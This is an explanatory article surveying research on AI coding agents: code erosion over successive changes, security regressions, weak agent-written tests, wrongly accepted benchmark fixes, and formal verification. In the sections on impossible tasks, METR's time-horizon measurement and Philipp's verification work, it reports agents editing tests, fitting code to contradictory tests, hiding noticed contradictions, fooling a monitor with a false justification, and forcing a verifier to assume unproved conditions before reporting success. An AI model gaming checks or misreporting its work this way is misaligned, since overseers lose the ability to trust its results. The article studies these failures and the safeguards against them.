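A program can produce the right results and still be badly organised. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems. In each, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it, taking three to eight steps in total. At each step, the agent gets a description of the new behaviour and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests, and each step's tests include all those from previous steps.

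One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. Suppose an agent puts all the searching into one function, with separate branches for each language. The requirements below come from the benchmark, but the figures and test results are invented:

| Step | New requirement | Search function: complexity, length | Erosion | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for text | 6, 25 lines | 0% | Pass |
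| 2 | Add JavaScript and C++ | 9, 36 lines | 0% | Pass |
| 3 | Search by the structure of the code | 16, 64 lines | 76% | Pass |
| 4 | Rewrite matching code automatically | 24, 100 lines | 86% | Pass |
| 5 | Add Go, Rust and Java | 30, 121 lines | 89% | Fail |

The benchmark's erosion score measures how much of a program's complexity is in a few overgrown functions. Each function has a mass equal to its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. In step 3, the search function has a mass of 16 × 8 = 128. If the other functions are simple and have a combined mass of 40, erosion is 128/168, or 76%. Erosion was zero in step 2 only because the search function's complexity had not yet risen above 10.

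By step 5, the agent has to add each new language to the branches for text search, structural search and rewriting. If it forgets to add Rust to the rewriting branch, the tool finds the right Rust code but can't rewrite it, and a test fails. If the agent had kept each language's rules in a single table, it would have only one place to edit. The tests in steps 1 to 4 could not reveal this difference because both designs gave the right results.

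Some of the benchmark's real solutions look much like this. In one, the search function had grown to 117 lines by step 5. On another problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly by writing nearly identical branches for seven command-line options.

Erosion increased in 77% of all runs, and no agent completed every step of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the 196 steps. An early failure that the agent never repairs makes all later steps fail too, so the remaining 85.2% is not a regression rate. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at about 55 steps, but at 26 of those it failed at least one test from an earlier step. Some of those older tests may never have passed. Agents also had to infer some unusual cases from the description, so a failure can reflect an unclear requirement.

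Across all agents, the share of steps that passed the main tests of the new behaviour fell from 65% at the first step to 36% at the last. These tests don't count old failures again, but a new feature may fail because it depends on an old one that doesn't work. The later steps may also be harder, and nobody tested whether agents do better on them when they start from well-organised code.

The researchers tried to improve the structure directly with a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model passed every test at only 18 steps, down from 29. GPT-5.3 Codex also wrote cleaner code but passed no more steps than before. These results suggest that bad structure was not the main cause of the failures.

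Eight steps may be too few for bad structure to do much harm. The measure may also miss the kind of structure that matters, since a program can have short, simple functions and still repeat its list of languages in five of them. On present evidence, agents' code becomes more convoluted, but it's much less clear that this makes their later changes fail.

Orlanski and colleagues also compared the agents' programs with 473 Python projects from GitHub. Average erosion was 0.68 for the agents' programs and 0.34 for the GitHub projects. The GitHub projects were often large and mature, while the agents' programs were small and new, so the difference doesn't come only from who wrote the code. The paper also finds that agents' code erodes five times faster, but this is hard to interpret because it compares agents' steps with people's commits, which are different units of work.

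### Properties that functional tests do not see

A change can leave every function working and still make the program easier to attack. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) took ten short C and Java programs in which they had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, each time starting from its latest version. They did this with four kinds of request: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or just make it better. Automatic scanners and people then checked all 400 resulting versions.

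The code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities per version in the first round and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Requests for features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, general requests to 67 and requests for security to 38. Even when the model was asked to make the code safer, only 27% of rounds produced a net improvement.

One program safely passed users' text to a database as data, separate from the database command. In the second round, the model removed this separation, and by the fourth it was building commands by joining pieces of text. If a web shop's search worked this way, a customer who typed "lamp" would still get a list of lamps, so an ordinary test would pass. But an attacker could type text that the database would treat as a command.

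The experiment has several limitations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and in results cited by Le and colleagues, it solved 22% of single issues, while GPT-5 solved 65% of the same set. The model also had to change the code in every round, whether or not it needed changing, and no scanner could reject a bad version. Shukla and colleagues found more vulnerabilities in more complex code, but they did not compare it with equally complex programs written in one go, so the increase could come from adding code rather than from repeated editing. They also don't report whether the programs still worked, so it is unclear how many vulnerable versions would have passed functional tests.

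*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) matched 806 real GitHub projects that had added settings for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It compared how the two groups changed over the same months. This accounts for differences that existed before adoption and trends that affected both groups, but not for events that affected only the adopters.

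After projects adopted Cursor, warnings from an automatic code scanner rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, compared with what the researchers would have expected without it. Projects also added more code, but only for about two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity persisted. A second analysis, which accounted more fully for how each project's code had grown, found no significant effect on warnings and an increase in complexity of about 9%.

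Most of the extra warnings probably came from having more code, not worse code. The increase is still a problem for a project that no one reviews, because ten faults in a large program can do as much harm as ten in a small one. But scanner warnings include false alarms, and the study did not count regressions.

He and colleagues also found that projects tended to add less code after their complexity rose. This supports the idea that complex code is harder to change, although developers may also have added less because they had stopped using Cursor. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, with a mix of models that are now old. The developers were also supervising the agent, so the results don't directly show what would happen without supervision.

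### How to tell the explanations apart

Only SWE-Milestone had agents do the same tasks on both their own code and the real project's code. That comparison rules out harder tasks as an explanation, but it doesn't fully separate accumulated errors from code that is harder to change, because an agent's own code can have both problems. The steady rate at which agents added new features suggests that accumulated errors mattered more. But agents needed more effort for milestones near the end of the sequence than for the same milestones done separately, which could come from either problem.

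A third starting point, the agent's own code with its known errors repaired but its structure unchanged, would help separate the effects of errors and structure. Suppose agents starting from well-organised code complete 85% of early tasks and 75% of late ones. On late tasks, they complete 60% from their own repaired code and 40% from their own unrepaired code. Harder tasks would then account for 10 percentage points of the decline, worse structure for 15 and accumulated errors for 20.

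Changing the order of the tasks would be another useful control. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends this for experiments on agents that learn from experience. When two features are independent, half the runs could add them in one order and half in the other. If the agent did worse on whichever feature came second, the difficulty of the features could not explain it.

### Stronger models and regression feedback

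| Benchmark | Successive changes | What the tests check | Results for leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO, Le and colleagues | One large change | New and existing behaviour, at the end | GPT-5.4 completes 25% of tasks; GLM-4.7 up to 40% |
| SWE-CI, Chen and colleagues | Up to 20 rounds | All tests of the later version, with results given to the agents | Two Claude Opus models avoid regressions in over half of tasks |
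| SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues | 9–23 milestones | New and existing behaviour, after each milestone | Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38%; Gemini 3 Pro passes every test at 13% of milestones |
| SlopCodeBench, Orlanski and colleagues | 3–8 steps | New behaviour and all earlier tests, hidden from the agent | GPT-5.5 passes every test at 14.8% of steps |

Newer models generally do better, but progress is uneven. In SWE-Milestone, Claude Opus rose from 26% to 36% between versions 4.5 and 4.6 in the same agent program, and OpenAI's Codex models rose from 13% to 29% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3. In SlopCodeBench, Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 showed no clear improvement, passing every test on 9.2%, 9.7% and 8.2% of steps. These papers do not include results for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, the models behind Abenhaïm's refactoring and Bun's port, so the scores probably understate what agents can do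 now. The results are more useful for identifying problems to look for than for estimating how often those problems occur today.

The effect of feedback is less certain. In SWE-CI, agents learned which tests had failed after each round and still caused regressions, but the researchers counted a regression even if the agent fixed it in the next round. In SWE-Milestone, agents could run tests themselves, and the highest-scoring ones did a moderate amount of testing. GPT-5.2 Codex, which rarely tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tested a lot, both scored poorly. These comparisons between models can't show how more testing would affect the same model.

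None of these experiments compares the same agent with and without a merge gate that blocks every change failing an old test. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (2026) describes a system that comes closer. It verifies each change before accepting it, then passes the change and the tests used to assess it on to later agents. Running SWE-Milestone with such a gate would show whether agents can keep making progress when they have to fix each regression before moving on. Carlini's compiler project suggests that this can become difficult, since new features kept breaking old ones even after he added stricter tests.

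A gate of functional tests could keep the errors those tests detect from accumulating, but it would not stop the unsafe database commands or the overgrown search function. To catch those, a project would need security scans and a fixed limit on complexity, like the limit on startup time that would catch a gradual slowdown in Spotify's app.

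## Experiments on code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Functional tests can also miss errors in the behaviour they are meant to check. Sometimes the tests are too weak to detect a mistake, as with the 38 tests that passed while the Kitchen Loop's backtesting service failed every job. In other cases, an agent writes code to pass the tests instead of doing the task. Stronger tests can fix the first problem, but they don't stop an agent from writing code just to pass them.

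### What agents' own tests check

Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, graded the tests in AIDev's 33,596 agent pull requests. They collected the lines that each pull request had added to each test file, which gave them 86,156 sets of lines. A program then searched each set for assertions and put it in one of eight categories. The examples here use the web shop:

| Grade | What the added lines check | Example for a $50 lamp with a 10% code |
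|---|---|---|
| Weak | Nothing | Calculate the total and ignore it |
| Weak | That a result exists | The total isn't empty |
| Weak | That something is true, without comparing values | The order is marked as discounted |
| Weak | That one part of the program called another | The checkout called the discount function |
| Weak | That the output matches a saved copy | The receipt is the same as last time |
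| Strong | A value | The total is $45 |
| Strong | An error, a type or the contents of a list | An expired code causes an error |
| Strong | At least two kinds of strong check | The total is $45, and an expired code causes an error |

About 80% of the sets were weak. This figure overstates the problem, because an agent may edit a test file that already contains good assertions. If the agent only renames a function there, the program grades the new lines as weak because they contain no check. Newly created test files are a fairer sample. The share of these with strong checks ranged from 18% for OpenAI's Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

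The grades also depend on the form of an assertion, not on whether it is right. A test that isLeapYear(1900) is false is exact, but it may count as weak because it doesn't compare two values. A test that a $50 gift card costs $45 with a discount code counts as strong, although it would fail if someone fixed the bug. Banik and colleagues did not grade human-written tests, so the results don't show that agents write worse tests than people. Their data end in July 2025, so the results also don't show that current agents do as badly.

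Pull requests with several kinds of strong check merged less often than those with only weak ones (59.7% compared with 72.6%), but they also added 4.2 times as much code and came from more popular projects. After adjusting for these differences and for the agent, task type and programming language, the odds of merging were 28% higher with the strongest tests. Maintainers may have valued the tests, or careful users may have got both better tests and better code from their agents. Most pull requests with only weak tests were still merged, and a merge gate that only requires a test file would not have stopped them.

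### Testing accepted fixes again

Researchers need a more reliable check than the tests to measure how often code passes them and is still wrong. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a real problem that a person has already fixed, so researchers can check new code against that fix. Most of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers checked for quality.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined fixes that three agents wrote and the SWE-bench benchmark accepted. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human programmer changed while fixing the same problem. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted fixes failed. A merge gate can block such fixes by running the whole test suite.

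The researchers then had a language model write tests that only one of the two fixes, the agent's or the human's, would pass. In these tests, 29.6% of the accepted fixes behaved differently from the human version. A fix can differ from the human one and still be correct, so the researchers examined 77 of the differing fixes by hand and judged 28.6% certainly wrong. Combining these results, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted fixes were wrong.

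One of the wrong fixes was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The human programmer corrected the check, while the agent switched it off in that mode. Ordinary points then worked again, but SymPy also accepted imaginary ones. The agent's fix passed because the benchmark only tested whether ordinary points worked.

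In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found more errors by running stronger tests on 11,041 accepted fixes from the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025. For each task, GPT-5 wrote new tests based on the human fix, then added tests for relevant lines that no test had run. It also wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed the existing tests, then wrote more tests to catch them, much as in mutation testing.

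The new tests rejected 2,184 of the accepted fixes, or 19.8%. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The first new tests exposed wrong fixes in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not run raised this only to 198, but adding tests aimed at plausible wrong fixes raised it to 251, just over half of the benchmark.

In one task, agents had to change how Django, a web framework, passes a password to a database program. The password must be text, so the human fix converts it first. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text, so another 25 fixes passed without the conversion. They would fail for anyone whose settings gave the password as a number.

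The 19.8% may be too high. In 53 tasks, the new tests at first required details of the human fix that a correct alternative might lack. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests, but excluding all 53 tasks lowers the figure to 15.2%. On the other hand, the new tests surely missed some errors. Of 100 rejected fixes the researchers examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but not others. The earlier tool *UTBoost* (2025) had found only 169 wrongly accepted fixes in SWE-bench Verified, so the number of known errors depends heavily on how thoroughly researchers search for them.

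If 11% to 20% of accepted changes were wrong, 500 merges would include 55 to 100 wrong changes. Many of these would be incomplete repairs rather than regressions, and the agents in both studies are now old. But a project that asks an agent for new code can't easily copy the remedy, because Yu and colleagues wrote their tests with the correct fix in front of them and the project doesn't have one.

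### Would maintainers merge them?

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written fixes and say whether they would merge them. Most of the fixes had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them who had written each fix.

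The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so their decisions were either noisy or stricter than the original decisions. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the models' fixes that passed the tests.

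The maintainers rejected some fixes in that half for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not solving the problem, so the whole half shouldn't be treated as faulty. They also had no automatic tests to run, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would. The maintainers still reported functional errors in code that had passed its tests, which is evidence that h, the chance that a reviewer notices what the checks missed, was above zero for these reviewers. The study doesn't give a value for h because nobody knows how many errors the maintainers overlooked.

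### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also reject correct code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved reliably in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the tasks, and behaviour that the task description didn't mention in 18.8%. One task's tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never used, so a correct solution with a different function name would fail.

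These percentages cover only tasks that a strong model often failed. About 82 of those tasks were flawed, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. Choosing tasks this way also makes weak tests hard to find, because a model fails less often when the tests accept wrong code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Agents working with a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers separately identified 249. The agents and researcher found that tests that checked too little were the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks, while the engineers found this in 9.4%. Yu and colleagues ran stronger tests on a sample from the same benchmark and found that weak tests were much more common. Agents' scores on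 the sample fell by an average of 16 points. People and agents who read a test suite probably miss many gaps that a well-chosen wrong solution would expose.

If a test wrongly rejects correct code, an agent that keeps working until the tests pass can only pass it by doing something other than the task. Rejecting correct code is therefore a less safe error for a merge gate than it looks, even though the rejection itself only takes time and lets nothing bad through.

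### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing tasks to contradict the description, so any code that passes them is wrong. In one version, a single expected result is wrong. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. An honest agent would fail every task, so the share of tasks an agent passes is its cheating rate.

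Agents had instructions to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one wrong expected result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Some agents altered the tests, and others wrote code that fitted the tests but not the description. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of short programming problems, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong expected result.

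A mutation score, the share of deliberately planted faults that a test suite catches, is weak evidence of how well the suite will catch an agent's errors. The faults are planted without regard to the tests, whereas an agent can read the tests and write code to pass them. A suite that catches 95% of planted faults may therefore catch far fewer of the errors an agent makes while trying to pass it.

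Zhong and colleagues tried several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Effect on cheating | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the tests | Fell to nearly zero | Agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Fell, especially for Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests | Agents could still write code to fit the tests |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1% | o3 still cheated on 33% |
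| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% | Claude Opus 4.1 fell only from 55% to 50% |
| A way to stop and ask for human help | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12% | Much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Read-only tests are easy to introduce and don't make honest work harder, so projects have little reason to do without them. Hidden tests offer more protection, and some companies already use them, as StrongDM does with its scenarios. Letting the agent ask for help is also promising, but a person has to answer. In a project without one, the loop could set the task aside and report the contradiction, as long as the agent isn't rewarded for avoiding that.

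### Newer models

Later experiments show large differences between models. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, such as checking whether a phrase is a palindrome. Each task had four correct tests and one that contradicted the task's description. Each of five models attempted every task six times, for 120 attempts per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used in Abenhaïm's refactoring, cheated in 103 attempts.

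A cheating rate of zero on one set of tasks is evidently a poor guide to whether Claude models will cheat on another. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave newer models the impossible LiveCodeBench problems, and Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of them.

| Source | Impossible tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, one wrong result | GPT-5 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | SWE-bench, contradictory tests | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% |
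| Zhong and colleagues | LiveCodeBench, one wrong result | GPT-5 2.9% |
| Ozer and Nti | 20 small tasks, one wrong test | GPT-5.6 Sol 86%, Qwen3.7-Plus 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 65%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 0% |
| Ghosh | LiveCodeBench, both versions | Claude Sonnet 5.5 21.7%, Opus 5.5 2.8%, Haiku 5.5 1.7% |

"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these results. Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the description, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An agent could not both follow the description and pass every test. When the researchers added one sentence saying that the description takes priority over the tests, none of the seven models cheated in a total of 280 attempts. Much of the earlier behaviour may therefore have come from ambiguity about which instruction took priority.

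The agents should still have reported the contradiction. The three models that cheated recognised it in their reasoning in 95% of attempts but clearly reported it in only 27%, so a person who read only their reports would usually not have learned that a test was wrong. A project also can't rely on a one-sentence instruction to prevent cheating, since Zhong and colleagues' instructions were at least as clear and GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the larger tasks.

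Agents also take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the agents had internet access, AI judges flagged 20–36% of the three stronger models' tasks for cheating, which the instructions had forbidden. The judges may have flagged some tasks by mistake, a doubt that doesn't arise when an agent passes an impossible task.

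It isn't clear whether the problem shrinks as models improve. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more on impossible tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower. The gap was smaller for stronger models but didn't disappear. The two results are compatible because the gap includes honest mistakes in cases the visible tests don't cover, and stronger models make fewer of those. Impossible tasks measure only what an agent does when it can't succeed honestly.

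### A score of 11 hours or 270

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted exploiting faults in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbade as cheating. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program.

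| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Every row covers the same model and the same attempts, but the result changes by a factor of at least 24 depending on how METR treats the attempts it identified as cheating. Even the lowest figure is too high if METR missed any cheating attempts, because those counted as successes.

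A merge gate that only runs tests counts every pass as a success, as in the table's last row. Someone who judged GPT-5.6 Sol by its pass rate would have thought it far more capable than METR did.

An AI monitor would help, but perhaps least on the tasks where a project most needs one. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check records of agents' work for cheating. The models caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, the agent had claimed its code was needed for compatibility with older versions, and the monitor accepted this even though the code contradicted the task.

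### What repeated attempts select

Gaps in the tests matter even when an agent isn't writing code just to pass them. If the agent keeps trying until the tests pass, it redoes every attempt with an error they catch, so any errors in the merged code are ones the tests miss.

Suppose a loop works on 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The tests catch about nine in ten wrong attempts at either kind, and each attempt is independent of the last:

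| Tasks | Correct attempts | Wrong, tests fail | Wrong, tests pass | Merged after one attempt | Merged with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 91, of which 1 wrong | 100, of which 1 wrong |
| 100 hard | 10% | 80% | 10% | 20, of which 10 wrong | 100, of which 50 wrong |
| **All 200** | | | | **111, of which 11 wrong (10%)** | **200, of which 51 wrong (26%)** |

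The tests are equally sensitive with one attempt and with unlimited attempts. But nearly all of the additional merges with unlimited attempts come from hard tasks, where a passing attempt is as likely to be wrong as right. Most of these tasks fail the tests if they get only one attempt, but they eventually pass and are merged if attempts are unlimited.

Real attempts aren't independent, because the agent reads the test failures and changes its code in response. It may then fix the real fault, or only the case in the error message. Zhong and colleagues compared single submissions with repeated ones that included feedback. Averaged over the models, repeated submissions raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on tasks with contradictory tests from 33% to 38%.

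Limiting the number of attempts reduces the harm. If each task in the example gets at most two attempts, as a change does at Stripe, 135 changes merge and 19 of them (14%) are wrong. The number of attempts also helps identify which changes are likely to be wrong. With unlimited attempts, about 10% of the changes that pass first time are wrong, compared with 45% of those that pass later. A merge gate could therefore record the number of attempts and send changes that needed several to a person, or to tests that the agent has never seen. A change that fails these hidden tests should not simply go back for another try, because retrying until it passes would again select for errors that those tests miss.

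## Machine-checked proofs in place of tests

An agent that keeps trying until its tests pass can end up with code that works only on the tested inputs. Formal verification, which uses proofs to check programs, avoids this because a proof covers every permitted input. If a merge gate required such a proof, the agent could not merge a change that broke a proved property, however many times it tried.

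Until recently, proofs took too much skilled work for most software. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose 8,700 lines of C had required 20 person-years of proof work by 2009, or about half a working day per line. Kleppmann expects language models to vastly reduce this work. If a model invents a false step, a proof checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. The checker is a program small enough for people to examine closely. Kleppmann thinks developers could then stop reading agents' code, just as they don't read the machine code their compilers produce.

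De Moura (2026), the chief architect of Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, makes a similar argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He warns that an agent can fit its code to any fixed set of tests, as he says happened with the agent-built C compiler, but "a proof cannot be gamed". He wants the checker to be independent of the companies that sell the models, and small enough to audit completely. A presentation by Lean (2026) lists several independently written checkers for Lean proofs, so a bug in one could show up as a disagreement with the others.

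### Proving that a list is sorted

This function puts a list of numbers in ascending order:

```
def sort(numbers):
    if numbers == []:
        return []
    return insert(numbers[0], sort(numbers[1:]))
```

It sorts everything after the first number, then calls `insert`, which puts the first number where it belongs in the sorted list.

Suppose the specification for the sorting function is that, for every input, no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. An empty list meets this condition because it has no numbers to be out of order. Now suppose the function correctly orders every list of nine numbers. Given ten numbers, it orders the last nine and uses `insert` to add the first. If a separate proof shows that `insert` always keeps an ordered list ordered, the ten numbers come out in order too. The same reasoning applies from any length to the next, so it covers every list.

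The agent writes this argument in a formal language. The checker confirms that each step follows from a permitted rule and the argument ends with the stated theorem about this function. If `insert` put numbers in the wrong place, no valid proof would exist.

But a much worse program also meets the specification:

```
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

An empty list is always in order, so the checker would rightly accept a proof of this program. The specification needs a second condition, that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Leaving out the last part would still let a wrong program through, as the input 2, 1, 2 shows:

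| Output | In order | In order, same numbers | In order, same numbers, same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1, 2 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 1, 2, 2 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

For plain numbers, the full specification allows only one output. But if the web shop sorted its orders by price, the specification would not determine which of two $50 orders comes first.

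### Verified programs with almost nothing to prove

When a specification omits a property, the gate still reports a valid proof and gives no warning that the property is unprotected. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with its own verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1% of Claude Opus 4.7's solutions to a set of short programming problems, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions stated no condition that the result had to meet. For these, the verifier had established only basic facts, such as that the program would eventually finish.

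Requiring a condition helps, but the condition can be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues describe a function that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only a result of at least 0. Returning 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would meet that specification. In the researchers' system, every proof had to refer to a separate specification, yet 11.5% of the verified programs in one set of tasks and 14.8% in another failed hidden tests. Some may have failed for reasons other than a weak specification, such as a faulty test or an error in translating the program from Dafny to Rust.

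People also write wrong specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small functions whose human-written specifications are the standard for judging agents' work. The audit found errors in 80 of the specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Experts got about half of the specifications wrong for functions a few lines long, so a specification for a whole product needs careful checking.

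### What random testing found in compilers

Compilers provide some of the best evidence that proofs prevent real faults. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program prints a number calculated from the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers it printed. Csmith avoids operations whose meaning the C standard leaves open, so if two numbers differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

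Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler the researchers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 incorrectly, so the program treated 1 as the larger number.

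They also tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program:

| Part of CompCert | Covered by the proof? | What Csmith exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which interprets the C code | Not fully at the time | Six bugs that silently produced wrong code |
| Description of the PowerPC processor | No, the proof assumed it was right | Two bugs that produced instructions with numbers too large for the processor; a later tool rejected them |
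| Middle part, which optimises the program | Yes | No wrong-code bugs |

CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011, Csmith had used about six years of processor time without finding any wrong-code bugs in the development version.

Csmith mainly tests the middle part of a compiler, and it found bugs there in every compiler tested except CompCert. The wrong-code bugs found in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover. This is good evidence that the proof made the difference, although random testing can't show that no bugs remain, and CompCert is a simpler compiler than GCC.

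### Software that agents have proved

De Moura reports that Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, to Lean with little human guidance. The main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than 1 GB and then decompressing it returns the original. The size limit comes from how the agent built the proof. The theorem would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both left the data unchanged, but the Lean version passed the library's existing tests, which helps to rule that out.

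kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, had an agent look for faults in the converted library through 105.8 million fuzzing runs. It found no memory faults in the library's own Lean code, but two bugs outside the proof. One was in the part that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program request that much memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program depends. Given a size close to the largest possible number, the runtime reserved only about 23 bytes and could then write far more data into them.

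The clean result for the proved part is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lean already prevents most memory faults and the fuzzing was not designed to detect wrong answers.

Agents can also help verify larger systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, an operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof, or 240 for each line of the kernel. A proof checker validated the proofs, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read them, but they planned the work in detail and helped design the specifications. They found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it. Their theorem covers the compiled kernel, so a compiler bug could not invalidate it.

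In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption and network protocols. Based on a single comparison, Philipp estimates that this took 20 to 40 times less human work than verifying by hand. For most of the software, the proofs showed only that it would not fail with errors such as reading outside a list. In the code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote logins, an agent swapped two values when calculating the encryption keys. Every proof passed, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the code against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

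Philipp's agent also bypassed the verifier. When it couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted a command that made the verifier assume them, and then reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded many pieces of code from verification. He caught both workarounds by reading its work. De Moura's claim that a proof can't be gamed therefore holds only if the agent can't change what it has to prove or what the verifier may assume.

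### How often agents succeed

Success rates depend heavily on how much of the work the agent has to do. On DafnyBench, where models fill in missing hints so that a verifier can prove the supplied code correct, the best score rose from about 68% to 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). On CLEVER, agents must also write the specification and the code. Its creators' best system completed one of the 161 problems. Sosso and colleagues' agents completed up to 96.2% of the problems that had no faulty specifications or other defects.

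Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes for each of 43 projects with fixed specifications. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

| Benchmark | What the agent writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof hints for existing code | 89% |
| CLEVER, problems without known defects | Specification, code and proof for a small function | 96.2% |
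| Vero | Code and proofs for a project | 27 of 43 projects |
| VeriContest, one group of problems | Specification, code and proof for a harder problem | 7.8% |

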